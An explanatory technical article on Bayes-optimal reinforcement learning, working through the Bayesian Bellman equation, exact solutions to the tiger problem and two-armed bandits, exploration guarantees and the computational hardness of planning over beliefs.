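# Approximating Bayes-optimal reinforcement learning with neural Q-functions: the Bayesian Bellman equation and its difficulties

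## Background: acting well in an environment one does not know

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents, which are programs or controllers that act repeatedly in an environment and receive a numerical reward after each action. The agent tries to earn as much reward as it can over time. Usually it does not know the environment in advance and has to learn about it by acting. Bayes-optimal reinforcement learning defines exactly what it means to do this well. The agent starts with a probability distribution over the environments it might be in and chooses the actions that earn the most reward on average over that distribution, taking into account how what it learns along the way can improve its later choices. Researchers can calculate these actions exactly only for small problems. For larger problems, they have tried to approximate them with neural networks.

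### Markov decision processes and the Bellman equation

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, and probabilities for the reward and the next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that nothing earlier than the current state affects those probabilities. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

The return is the sum of rewards from some moment onwards, with a reward that arrives *k* steps later multiplied by γ^k. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, keeps an endless sum finite and gives earlier rewards more weight. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a racing game where the reward is 1 at the finish and 0 everywhere else, so without discounting a slow lap would score as well as a fast one. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also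 interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step.

The Q-function of a policy, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy afterwards. The optimal Q-function belongs to the best policy, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

Here R is the expected immediate reward and P is the probability of each next state. The equation replaces a sum over the whole future with the immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the best action in the next state. The right-hand side, viewed as a map from one value function to another, is the Bellman operator. To act optimally, an agent with the optimal Q-function only needs to pick the action with the highest value in each state.

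A machine with two states makes a small example. It is either working or broken, and γ is 0.8.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Optimal Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Run fast | 10 | Working (3/4) or broken (1/4) | 40 |
| Working | Run slowly | 7 | Working | 39 |
| Broken | Repair | −2 | Working | 30 |
| Broken | Wait | 0 | Broken | 24 |

The best value is 40 in the working state and 30 in the broken one. Running fast is therefore worth 10 + 0.8 × (0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 30) = 40. Anyone who knows the probabilities can find these values by value iteration, which starts from a guess and applies the Bellman operator repeatedly. From a guess of zero for both states, the largest error in the state values falls from 40 to 30, then 24, then 19.2. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the procedure always converges. This is planning in a known MDP and involves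 no learning.

### Q-learning with a neural network

Q-learning does not need the probabilities because it learns from experience. Each step gives the agent a transition, which consists of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The agent then computes a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action under its current estimates. The difference between this target and the current estimate for that state and action is the temporal-difference error, and the agent moves the estimate a fraction of the way toward the target.

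Suppose the agent currently estimates the value of running fast at 30 and of repairing at 20, and its estimates for the alternatives are lower. It runs fast, earns 10, and the machine breaks. The target is 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 26, the error is −4, and with a step size of 0.1 the estimate falls to 29.6. If the machine had kept working, the target would have been 34 and the estimate would have risen. Both targets depend on the agent's own estimates, 20 in the first case and 30 in the second. Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping. With a separate table entry for every state and action, the entries still converge to the optimal Q-values as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

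Most interesting environments have too many states for a table of values, so a neural network estimates the values instead. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared temporal-difference error, treating the target as a fixed label. But the same network produces the label, so the label changes whenever the weights do. Murphy describes how training can fail when it combines function approximation, bootstrapping, and data from a policy other than the one the agent is learning about. A counterexample by Baird has seven states and no rewards, so the correct value of every state is zero. The approximator could represent these values exactly by setting every weight to zero, yet the weights grow without bound during training.

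Two techniques made Q-learning with neural networks workable. The first is the replay buffer, a store of past transitions that training samples at random. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which trained a network on screen images from video games, notes that this improves data efficiency because each transition can be used in many updates. Random sampling also breaks up the strong correlation between successive steps. The second is the target network, a copy of the Q-network that supplies the training targets. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) describes the usual method of copying the Q-network's weights to the target network at fixed intervals and leaving them unchanged in between. This keeps the targets stable long enough for the Q-network to fit them.

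The target is also biased upward, because it takes a maximum over noisy estimates and the largest of these tends to be too large. Neither device corrects this bias. The common remedy is to choose the next action with one network and estimate its value with another.

### Prior, posterior and two kinds of uncertainty

None of these methods tracks how sure the agent is. A Q-value estimate of 30 could come from one trial or a thousand. Bayesian inference does track this uncertainty, in steps that Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) describe for any unknown quantity in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*. One chooses a prior, which is a probability distribution expressing one's beliefs before seeing data, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of each possible observation for each value of the unknown. When data arrive, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of those data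 and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. This gives the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next observation.

If a coin's bias is unknown and every value between 0 and 1 is considered equally likely, the prior is Beta(1, 1). Each head adds one to the first number, and each tail adds one to the second. After three heads in four flips, the posterior is Beta(4, 2), with a mean of 2/3 and a standard deviation of about 0.18, so the bias is still very uncertain. After 750 heads in 1,000 flips, the mean is about 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.014.

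The uncertainty that shrank is epistemic, which means it came from a lack of data and more data reduced it. The remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. Someone who knows that the coin lands heads three times in four, and bets on heads every time, still loses a quarter of the bets on average. The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) also uses a coin to show that a full physical description of the toss would make the outcome partly predictable, so some of the uncertainty that had seemed aleatoric would be epistemic.

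*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) observes that the distinction between ignorance and chance can be irrelevant to a single forced choice. A gambler with one bet to place needs only the probability of heads, which is 2/3 after those four flips. The distinction matters to an agent that will act many times, because the agent can give up reward now to reduce its ignorance and gain more later.

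### The exploration problem and the Bayesian answer

An agent that does not know its environment faces the exploration problem. If it always takes the action that currently looks best, it may never discover a better one, but it loses reward if it keeps experimenting. The simplest fix in ordinary Q-learning is to act at random a small fraction of the time. This produces data, but it spends as much effort on what the agent already knows as on what it does not.

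Suppose the machine is one of two types, equally likely. Running fast breaks the sturdy type with probability 1/4, as before, and the fragile type with probability 3/4. Everything else is the same. The agent should run a sturdy machine fast, for a value of 40, and a fragile one slowly, for a value of 35. Averaged over the types, running fast breaks the machine with probability 1/2. An agent that plans with this average alone values running fast at 34.4 and running slowly at 35, so it runs slowly. Since slow running never breaks either type, the agent never learns which type it has, and it keeps running the machine slowly forever, even if it is sturdy.

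The agent can also plan to learn from what happens. It first runs the machine fast once. If the machine keeps working, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it is sturdy from 1/2 to 3/4, and the agent keeps running it fast. If the machine breaks, the probability drops to 1/4, and the agent repairs it and runs it slowly from then on. This plan is worth 35.15, slightly more than the 35 from never running it fast, even though the first fast run looked like a loss when the calculation left out learning. If the agent also revises its decision after every later run, the value rises to about 35.3.

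That last plan is the Bayes-optimal policy for this prior, which is the policy with the highest expected return averaged over the possible MDPs, accounting for what the agent will learn while acting. It need not be the best policy for the machine the agent actually has. An agent told the type at the outset would average 37.5, and experimenting cannot beat that. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) states that, in general, the Bayes-optimal policy's expected performance cannot exceed that of the optimal policy for a known model, and that it equals it in degenerate cases such as a prior that allows only the true MDP.

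The agent's belief is its current posterior over MDPs. Adding the belief to the state turns the learning problem into a planning problem, the Bayes-adaptive MDP. For the machine, a state is now a pair, such as "working, sturdy with probability 1/2". Running fast from there leads half the time to "working, sturdy with probability 3/4" and half the time to "broken, sturdy with probability 1/4". The agent knows these transition probabilities because its belief already accounts for its ignorance, so this is an ordinary MDP. Its Bellman equation is the Bayesian Bellman equation, and the Q-function depends on the belief, or on the whole history of observations that produced it.

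A Bayes-adaptive MDP is a special case of an older construction, the partially observable MDP, in which the agent knows the rules of the environment but cannot see its state and has to infer it from imperfect observations. The agent's belief is then a distribution over hidden states, and it again plans over beliefs. In the Bayes-adaptive case, the hidden part of the state is the environment's unknown parameters, which never change. The tiger problem, a standard small example, fits both descriptions. A tiger waits behind one of two doors, and the agent may give up some reward for noisy hints before it opens one. The tiger's position can be treated equally well as a hidden state of one environment or as the unknown parameter that distinguishes two environments.

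In *Bayesian Exploration Networks*, Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2024) claim that Bayesian agents face no dilemma between exploring and exploiting, and that the dilemma is a pathology of non-Bayesian methods. This is right in the sense that, given a prior, the trade-off has a definite answer, and finding it is a matter of computation. But the difficulty moves to choosing the prior, because "optimal" means optimal on average under that prior. With a prior that gave the sturdy type a chance of only one in a hundred, the Bayes-optimal agent would run the machine slowly for ever, even if it were sturdy. Murphy compares the Bayesian aim with its main rival, which is to keep the worst-case regret small, where regret is the shortfall against a policy that knows the true environment. The rival approach needs no prior and copes better with changes nobody modelled, but it cannot draw on prior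 knowledge in the same way, and the designer has to invent the exploration rule by hand.

### Origins, and two ways to learn

The idea is older than modern reinforcement learning. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues trace it to dual control, a branch of control engineering that dates back to Feldbaum (1961) and explicitly represents uncertainty about a system's parameters. Fellows and colleagues credit Martin (1967) with solving the Bayesian problem by planning, and Duff (2002) with the Bayes-adaptive MDP. Some later accounts, such as *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025), say that Duff first proposed the approach, which leaves out Martin's work 35 years earlier.

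The field usually uses Duff's concrete formulation, in which the agent keeps a count for every possible next state for each state and action. The counts define a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the coin's Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. With counts of 3 and 1, the predicted probability of the first next state is 3/4. Each observed transition adds one to the matching count. The augmented state is the ordinary state together with the table of counts.

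A method that keeps such a table is model-based, meaning that the agent learns the transition and reward probabilities and plans with them. A model-free method, such as Q-learning, learns Q-values or a policy from experience without estimating those probabilities. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report some evidence that model-based methods do better with little data, and that model-free methods may be more efficient when good policies have a simpler structure than the environment, though researchers disagree about this. In the Bayesian setting, as Fellows and colleagues define the terms, a model-based method places its prior over the reward and transition distributions of the MDP, whereas a model-free method places it over the Bellman operator. The model-free choice is attractive because a bootstrapped target is a single number, while the next state may be an image with thousands of pixels.

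## The Bayesian Bellman equation and an exact solution by hand

Adding the belief to the state turned the machine of unknown type into an ordinary planning problem. The same construction works for any prior over MDPs, and the tiger problem is small enough to solve exactly this way by hand.

A tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. At each step the agent opens the left door, opens the right door, or listens. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −500, and opening the other gives +10. Listening gives −1 and a hint about which side the tiger is on. Each hint is independently correct with probability 0.85. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent starts by considering the two positions equally likely. After opening a door, it returns to the start and chooses again. The tiger never moves, so an agent that has found the gold can collect 10 at every later step.

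Fellows and colleagues use these rewards in their version of the problem, which they take from a 1998 paper by Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra. They give the hint probabilities as 0.85 for the correct side and 0.1 for the wrong side, which do not sum to one. Changing the 0.1 to 0.15 fixes this.

### Averaging over the unknown environment

Let φ stand for whatever the agent does not know. In the tiger problem φ has two values, "tiger left" and "tiger right". In a larger problem it may be a long list of transition probabilities. Each φ picks out an ordinary MDP, which gives the probability of a reward *r* and a next state *s′* after action *a* in state *s*. A history *h* is the full record of states, actions and rewards so far, and Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior:

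$$P(\phi \mid h) \;\propto\; P(\phi)\prod_{i} P(r_i, s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i,\phi)$$

The product has one factor for each step and none for the agent's choices. The agent chose its actions from the history, without seeing φ, so the probabilities of those choices are the same under every φ and cancel.

The agent can now forecast the next step by averaging the forecasts of all the environments, each weighted by its posterior probability:

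$$P(r,s'\mid h,a)=\sum_{\phi} P(\phi\mid h)\,P(r,s'\mid s,a,\phi)$$

If φ is continuous, an integral replaces the sum. In the tiger problem, each hint is a next state. Before any hints, the agent expects the next one to point left with probability 1/2. After one hint pointing left, the posterior probability of "tiger left" is 0.85, and the next hint points left with probability 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745. The first hint changes this probability only because the tiger's position is unknown. Since the averaged transition probabilities depend on past hints, the averaged process is not an MDP on the original states.

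It becomes an MDP when the whole history serves as the state. The history and the action together fix the probabilities of the next reward and next state, and appending these to the record gives the next history, *h′*. Multiplying the forecasts along a history gives the same probability as drawing φ from the prior and then running that environment. A policy's expected return in the new MDP is therefore its return averaged over the prior, which is exactly what a Bayes-optimal agent maximises. The ordinary Bellman equation for this MDP is the Bayesian Bellman equation:

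$$Q^*(h,a) = \mathbb{E}_{r,s'\sim P(\cdot\mid h,a)}\Big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(h',a')\Big]$$

The unknown φ appears in the equation only inside the average. If rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, each application of the corresponding Bellman operator multiplies the largest error by at most γ, just as in a known MDP. Only one bounded function therefore satisfies the equation, so any bounded values that satisfy it are optimal.

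### When a belief or a table of counts can replace the history

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) writes the new state as a pair, the current state and the history, and points out that the history together with the prior is enough to work out the posterior. It usually holds more than the agent needs. The hints "left, left, right" and "right, left, left" lead to the same posterior, and the posterior fixes every later forecast. Two histories that end in the same state with the same posterior therefore have the same optimal values, and the belief *b* can stand in for the history. Murphy gives this form of the equation for the case where the agent knows the rewards:

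$$V^*(s,b)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,b,a)\,V^*(s',b')\Big]$$

Here *b′* is the belief that Bayes' rule produces from *b* once the agent has seen *s′*. The equation needs no second average over possible next beliefs because, as Kolter and Ng (2009) show in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, the old belief, the action and the next state together determine the new belief. If the rewards are unknown too, the update must also use the observed rewards as evidence. In the tiger problem, the reward from opening a door reveals where the tiger is.

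When the environment has finitely many states and actions, a table of transition counts can replace the belief. The probability of a history is a product of transition probabilities, and the order of the factors does not matter, so the agent only has to remember its current state and how often each transition occurred. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* notes that this considerably reduces the number of states in the Bayes-adaptive MDP.

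*Tree Exploration for Bayesian RL Exploration* (2009) works out the most convenient case, an independent Dirichlet prior for each state-action pair. The updated table of counts is then itself the posterior. If the prior links different states, for example because every square of a floor is equally slippery, the counts still determine the posterior, but the agent has to compute it from them.

The saving is large in a bandit, a problem where the agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, with unknown payoffs in an environment that otherwise never changes. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, describes a trial of two treatments in which each patient either responds or does not. The complete state is four numbers, the successes and failures on each treatment. Until a door opens, the tiger problem needs only one number, the lead, which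 is the number of hints for one side minus the number for the other. This is enough because each hint for the left multiplies the odds of "tiger left" by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67, and each hint for the right divides them by the same factor, so opposite hints cancel.

Even in this compact form, the counts can grow without limit. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) notes that the extended MDP has infinitely many states, but that an exact solution exists for any finite number of steps from a given starting point. The tiger problem also has an exact solution over an infinite number of steps, because the agent soon has reason to stop listening.

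### Opening a door, and the price of a hint

Once the agent opens a door, it knows where the tiger is, whichever door it chose. From the next step on it takes the gold every time, which is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. If the agent believes with probability *p* that a door is safe, opening it is worth

$$10p - 500(1-p) + 0.9\times 100 \;=\; 510p - 410.$$

At the prior, *p* is 1/2 and opening either door is worth −155. After one hint, the favoured door is safe with probability 0.85, and opening it is worth 23.5. With a lead of two, *p* is 0.7225/0.745, or about 0.970, and opening the favoured door is worth 84.6.

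Fellows and colleagues give different figures in one of their proofs. They print −155 as the value of opening the tiger's door and −27.5 as the value of opening a door at the prior. The first should be −500 + 90 = −410, and the second should be the average of −410 and 100, which is −155. Their argument still holds, because it requires only that opening a door at the prior be worse than listening forever, which is worth −10.

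Now the agent hears exactly one hint and must then open a door. If it had to choose the door before hearing the hint, that door would be worth 23.5 after a favourable hint and −333.5 after an unfavourable one. These average to −155, the same as without the hint. With the reward of −1 for listening and the discount of 0.9 for waiting a step, the plan would be worth −1 + 0.9 × (−155) = −140.5. If the agent instead hears the hint first and then opens the door it favours, it gets 23.5 in both cases, so the plan is worth −1 + 0.9 × 23.5 = 20.15.

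The difference of about 161 arises entirely because the maximum in the Bayesian Bellman equation is inside the expectation, so the agent chooses the best action separately for each history that might follow. The average of those best values is at least as high as the value of the best single action fixed in advance, and it is higher whenever the new information would change what the agent does. The equation therefore includes the value of information, in units of reward, without a separate exploration bonus.

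### The full solution

The agent does not have to stop at one hint. Consider the plan of listening until one side leads by two hints and then opening the other door. Write V₀, V₁ and V₂ for the value of this plan with no lead, a lead of one and a lead of two. From a lead of one, the next hint extends the lead with probability 0.745 and cancels it with probability 0.255. This gives

$$V_0 = -1 + 0.9\,V_1, \qquad V_1 = -1 + 0.9\,(0.745\,V_2 + 0.255\,V_0), \qquad V_2 = 84.6.$$

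Substituting the first equation into the second gives V₁ ≈ 69.9, and from that V₀ ≈ 61.9.

These are the values of one plan. To show that no plan does better, we only need to check that they satisfy the Bayesian Bellman equation, meaning that the plan's action has the highest value at each lead.

| Lead | Probability that the favoured door is safe | Open the favoured door | Listen | Best action |
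|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −155 | 61.9 | Listen |
| 1 | 0.85 | 23.5 | 69.9 | Listen |
| 2 | 0.970 | 84.6 | 82.3 | Open |
| 3 | 0.995 | 97.2 | 86.5 | Open |

At a lead of three, one more hint would leave the lead at two or four, and the agent would open the same door in both cases. Listening therefore only subtracts 1 and delays the 97.2 by a step, so its value is −1 + 0.9 × 97.2 = 86.5. The same reasoning applies to every larger lead.

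The decision at a lead of two is much closer. Another hint would cut the lead to one with probability 0.17, and the agent would then keep listening. Having that option is worth about 7.2. But the hint subtracts 1 from the return, and delaying an opening worth 84.6 by one step subtracts another 8.5, so opening is slightly better. Every action in the plan passes the test, so 61.9 is the exact Bayes-optimal value. Opening as soon as one side leads by one would be worth 20.15, as before, and waiting for a lead of three would be worth 59.9.

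The hints can be analysed in pairs. With probability 0.7225 both hints in a pair are right, with probability 0.0225 both are wrong, and otherwise they cancel and the agent starts again. The agent hears 2.7 hints on average before opening a door, and it opens the tiger's door about 3 times in 100. The value of 61.9 is an average over very different returns, including about 79 when the first two hints are right and about −334 when both are wrong. An agent told the tiger's position at the outset would get 100, so not knowing it lowers the expected return by 38, even when the agent acts optimally.

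Many practical algorithms give the agent a bonus for actions that reduce its uncertainty. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) build such a bonus into their definition of the Bayes-adaptive MDP, which they say differs slightly from the usual one. In an exact solution, the bonus would count the same information twice. In the tiger problem, a bonus of 3 for one more hint at a lead of two would be enough to make the agent listen when it should open. A bonus can, however, stand in for planning that the agent cannot carry out. Caron and colleagues warn that a bonus that never fades can pull the learned policy away from the optimal one, so they design theirs to shrink to zero as the agent becomes certain.

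### What Bayes-optimality does not promise

The 61.9 depends on the prior. Suppose a designer gives the agent a prior of 0.97 that the left door is safe, when the tiger is in fact equally likely to be behind either door. That belief is the same as a lead of two, so the Bayes-optimal action is to open the left door at once, even though the agent's true average is −155 rather than the 84.6 it expects.

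Opening a door at least corrects the mistaken belief. A prior that gives the truth zero probability is worse, because Bayes' rule can never raise that probability. Kolter and Ng saw a milder form of this problem when they ran an approximate Bayesian algorithm on a five-state chain. Weak priors made little difference, but a wrong prior with a lot of weight hurt performance.

Even with a sound prior, a Bayes-optimal agent may never find the best action, as an exact calculation for a two-armed bandit shows. The agent knows that one arm always pays 0.6. The other pays 1 with a probability that is equally likely to be 3/4 or 1/4, and otherwise pays nothing. The discount factor is again 0.9. The uncertain arm pays only 0.5 on average, but it is still worth trying because its probability of paying may be 3/4. The Bayes-optimal plan is worth 6.25, compared with 6 for always taking the sure arm.

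Under this plan the agent plays the uncertain arm until its failures outnumber its successes. The probability that the arm is good has then fallen to 1/4, and the agent switches to the sure arm. It never switches back, because playing the sure arm provides no new information, so its belief and best action stay the same. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) observes that this happens under any rule that depends only on the posterior when one of the two arms has a known, fixed payoff.

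If the uncertain arm is the good one, failures will outnumber successes at some point with probability 1/3. The agent then gives up an arm that yields an average of 0.75 per step and takes 0.6 per step forever. Its reasoning is still correct, because given what it has observed when it switches, the arm is bad with probability 3/4, and the expected loss from continuing to try it exceeds the expected gain.

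Michael Rothschild showed this in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974). *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (Fudenberg and He, 2026) states more generally that, with a fixed discount factor, an agent that plans perfectly still risks settling on the worse arm permanently.

Computer scientists often ask for a guarantee that rules this out. An algorithm is PAC-MDP, short for "probably approximately correct" in an MDP, if with high probability it comes within a small margin ε of the optimal policy on all but a limited number of steps. That number can grow at most polynomially with the size of the problem and the required precision and confidence. The optimal policy here is the best one for the actual environment, regardless of the prior.

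Kolter and Ng prove that an algorithm fails this test if it adds an exploration bonus to the estimated reward and shrinks that bonus faster than 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of times the agent has tried an action. Their counterexample is also a bandit. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4, and the other gives a known reward slightly below 3/4. After enough tries, the bonus is too small to make up for an unlucky run on the better arm. With probability above 0.15, the agent then moves to the known arm and stays there.

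From this they conclude that Bayesian exploration itself is not PAC-MDP. However, their theorem covers algorithms with a bonus, and a Bayes-optimal agent uses none. For the Bayes-optimal agent they offer an intuition, that an agent maximising reward over a limited horizon gains nothing from exploration that cannot increase its reward within that horizon. The bandit with the 0.6 arm shows directly that the Bayes-optimal agent is not PAC-MDP. When the uncertain arm is good, the agent still switches with probability 1/3. Its policy is then worth 6 while the best policy is worth 7.5, so it falls short by 1.5 at every later step, and no polynomial limit on the number of bad steps can hold.

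This problem is less serious when the agent is more patient. If the discount factor in the same bandit rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the agent keeps trying the uncertain arm until failures outnumber successes by three, and its chance of abandoning a good arm drops from 1/3 to 1/27. Fudenberg and He prove a general theorem of this kind. Whatever the true parameters are, the agent's average loss per step, compared with an agent that knows the true payoffs, tends to zero as the discount factor approaches 1.

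Fudenberg and He's proof first compares the optimal policy with a simple one that samples every action many times and then sticks with the apparent best. A patient agent loses almost nothing by sampling, so the optimal policy cannot lose much either, on average over the agent's beliefs. The harder step is to extend this result from the average to each true parameter, which requires a prior with enough probability near the truth. They require the prior's density to stay within fixed bounds relative to a product of Dirichlet distributions. They also construct a prior that breaks this condition by placing some probability on a single point, under which every optimal policy chooses an inferior arm forever at some true parameter. Their theorem covers bandits and some generalisations of them, where a bad choice reduces reward but leaves every option open. It does not cover MDPs in general, where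 one bad action may lead to a state from which the agent cannot return.

Researchers disagree about which aim to adopt, and Jacko groups work on bandits into schools accordingly. The school that follows Herbert Robbins puts identifying the better arm above everything else. The schools of Donald Berry and John Gittins balance learning against earning, according to the length of the trial or the discount factor. In a trial with few patients left to treat, finding the better treatment with certainty may sacrifice more reward than it can gain. If the result will guide the treatment of many later patients whom the reward does not count, stopping early is a poor choice, and the fault lies in the reward and horizon the designer chose.

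An algorithm that uses a Bayesian model can still meet the stricter guarantee. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) plans in the posterior-average MDP and replaces part of the estimated reward with a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which gets more weight where the agent knows less. For a broad class of priors, the paper bounds both the total regret and the number of steps on which the agent falls short by more than ε. Under further conditions on the prior, both bounds are close to the best that any algorithm could achieve. With priors in this class, the uncertainty measure shrinks at the rate 1/√*n*, which is just slow enough that Kolter and Ng's theorem does not apply. Such an agent keeps exploring after a Bayes-optimal agent with the same prior would have stopped, so it gives up some expected reward under that prior in return for a guarantee about the actual environment.

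## Why the exact solution is out of reach beyond small problems

The tiger problem can be solved on paper because the agent can summarize everything it has learned from its hints in one number, the lead. Most problems need a much larger summary. Fellows and colleagues name three obstacles: the agent has to compute the posterior over environments, average its forecasts over that posterior, and plan through every belief it might later hold. *VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that both tracking the belief and planning with it remain typically intractable. In some problems, planning is intractable even though the agent can update its belief with a single addition.

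### Computing the posterior and averaging over it

Rescaling is the hard part of Bayes' rule because it requires a total over all candidate environments. An MDP with 5 states and 2 actions has ten state-action pairs with four free transition probabilities each, so φ is a list of 40 numbers. A grid with ten values for each number would have 10⁴⁰ points.

With a Dirichlet prior, the agent only has to keep its table of counts, not the grid. This shortcut depends on the form of the model, and it has no equivalent when φ is, say, the weights of a neural network that predicts the next camera image.

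Fellows and colleagues write that the computation needed to infer the posterior and average over it grows exponentially with the number of parameters. That describes a grid well but is too pessimistic about the averaging, because an agent that can draw environments from its posterior can average their forecasts. With 10,000 independent draws, the standard error of a forecast probability is at most 0.005, regardless of the number of parameters. The hard parts are getting the draws and repeating the sampling and averaging for every belief the planner considers.

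### How much data a high-dimensional model needs

High-dimensional states also cause a statistical problem, which no amount of computing removes. To predict the next state, the agent has to learn a probability distribution over as many dimensions as the state has. Fellows and colleagues illustrate the cost with kernel density estimation, a method that places a small bump on each sample and adds the bumps up. With the best bump width, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to

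$$N^{-4/(n+4)}$$

where *N* is the number of samples and *n* the number of dimensions. Halving the error takes about 2.8 times as many samples in two dimensions and 11.3 times as many in ten. The reason is that nearby samples become rare. A region covering a tenth of the range on every axis takes up a hundredth of a square, but only one part in ten billion of a ten-dimensional cube.

They also quote sample sizes, which they credit to a 2006 textbook by the statistician Larry Wasserman. When the true distribution is Gaussian, the method needs 19 samples in two dimensions and 842,000 in ten to bring the error below 0.1. A direct calculation reproduces both numbers if "error" means the squared relative error at the centre of the bell curve. With an error of 0.1, the estimate there is typically off by about 32% of the true density. The same calculation gives 4 samples in one dimension, which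 is the relevant case for a bootstrapped target.

These figures result from assuming almost nothing about the distribution except that it is smooth. If we knew in advance that it was Gaussian, we would have to estimate only 65 numbers in ten dimensions, and a few hundred samples would do that reasonably well. The figures also come from a non-Bayesian method. Fellows and colleagues expect posteriors to concentrate more slowly in high dimensions too, which is plausible, but the kernel result does not prove it. Slow learning keeps an agent uncertain for longer and gives it more future beliefs to plan for, but it does not make the agent less Bayes-optimal.

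### Counting the future beliefs

In some problems, the posterior and the forecasts follow directly from counts, so the remaining computation is planning. One example is a two-armed bandit with yes-or-no payoffs. After 100 pulls, its four counts of successes and failures add up to 100, which they can do in 103 × 102 × 101 / 6 = 176,851 ways, few enough for a computer to handle easily.

The MDP with 5 states and 2 actions needs 50 counts, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Fifty counts can add up to 10 in about 63 billion ways, so there are at most that many tables after 10 steps. This bound is loose because each step must start in the state where the previous one ended. From a fixed starting state, each step has 2 possible actions and 5 possible next states, which gives 10 billion histories of 10 steps and therefore at most 10 billion tables.

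| Problem | Steps | Histories | Distinct counts or leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, listening only | 10 | 1,024 | 11 |
| Two-armed bandit | 100 | about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 176,851 |
| MDP, 5 states and 2 actions | 10 | 10¹⁰ | at most 10¹⁰ |
| MDP, 5 states and 2 actions | 44 | 10⁴⁴ | at most 7 × 10²⁶ |

The last row is there because ten steps are too few for most purposes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, an agent has to look 44 steps ahead to guarantee that the discounted rewards after that point total less than 0.1.

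Replacing histories with counts helps much more in the bandit than in the five-state MDP. For long histories, the number of count tables grows like a power of the number of steps, and the exponent is the number of counts that can vary freely. This is 3 in the bandit and 45 in the MDP, where the 50 counts must add up to the number of steps and the chaining rule determines four more. Doubling the number of steps therefore multiplies the number of tables by about 8 in the bandit and eventually by about 35 trillion in the MDP.

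### What the hardness results prove

Complexity theory gives strong evidence that no algorithm can efficiently find the optimal action in every problem, even if it avoids visiting every belief. The class P contains the problems that can be solved in time polynomial in the length of their description. PSPACE contains those that can be solved with polynomial memory and any amount of time. A problem in PSPACE is complete if every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it, so a fast algorithm for one complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of PSPACE. Nobody has proved that such an algorithm is impossible, but very few researchers expect one.

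*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proves that planning in a known, fully observed MDP is P-complete, so it can be done in polynomial time, and that finite-horizon planning in a partially observable MDP is PSPACE-complete. Adding the belief to the state turns a partially observable problem into a fully observed MDP, but this MDP can be exponentially larger than the description of the original problem. An algorithm that runs in polynomial time in the size of the MDP can therefore take exponential time in the size of that description.

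An agent learning an unknown environment faces a special case in which the hidden part never changes. A special case can be easier than the general one, so the 1987 result does not show that this problem is hard. *MOMDPs* (Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues, 2012) shows that, for hidden-model MDPs, deciding whether some policy collects more than a given amount of reward over a finite horizon is still PSPACE-complete. In these problems, the agent sees the state perfectly and knows a finite list of candidate MDPs, one of which is the true MDP throughout.

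The proof by Chadès and colleagues starts from a guessing game already known to be PSPACE-hard. The world is in one of several equally likely states. The player can ask a limited number of questions, each answered at random from the answers consistent with the true state, and then tries to name that state for a reward. Chadès and colleagues turn each possible world into a candidate MDP, the latest answer into the visible state, and the questions and final guesses into actions. The best policy in the resulting problem is the best way to play the game.

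The tiger problem resembles this game, with listening as the question and opening a door as the guess. The agent in the tiger problem has only one question and decides when to stop asking it, while the player in the guessing game must choose among many questions, and the best next one depends on the answers so far. The proof also uses one candidate MDP for each possible world, so it does not show that problems with two or three candidates are hard.

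Settling for a simpler policy only partly helps. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* considers partially observable MDPs in which the policy must have a short description. Finding the best such policy is NP^PP-complete. Even calculating one policy's expected reward exactly is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. Estimating that reward is much easier, since one can simulate the policy many times and average the returns. Methods that train a policy on simulated environments rely on such estimates.

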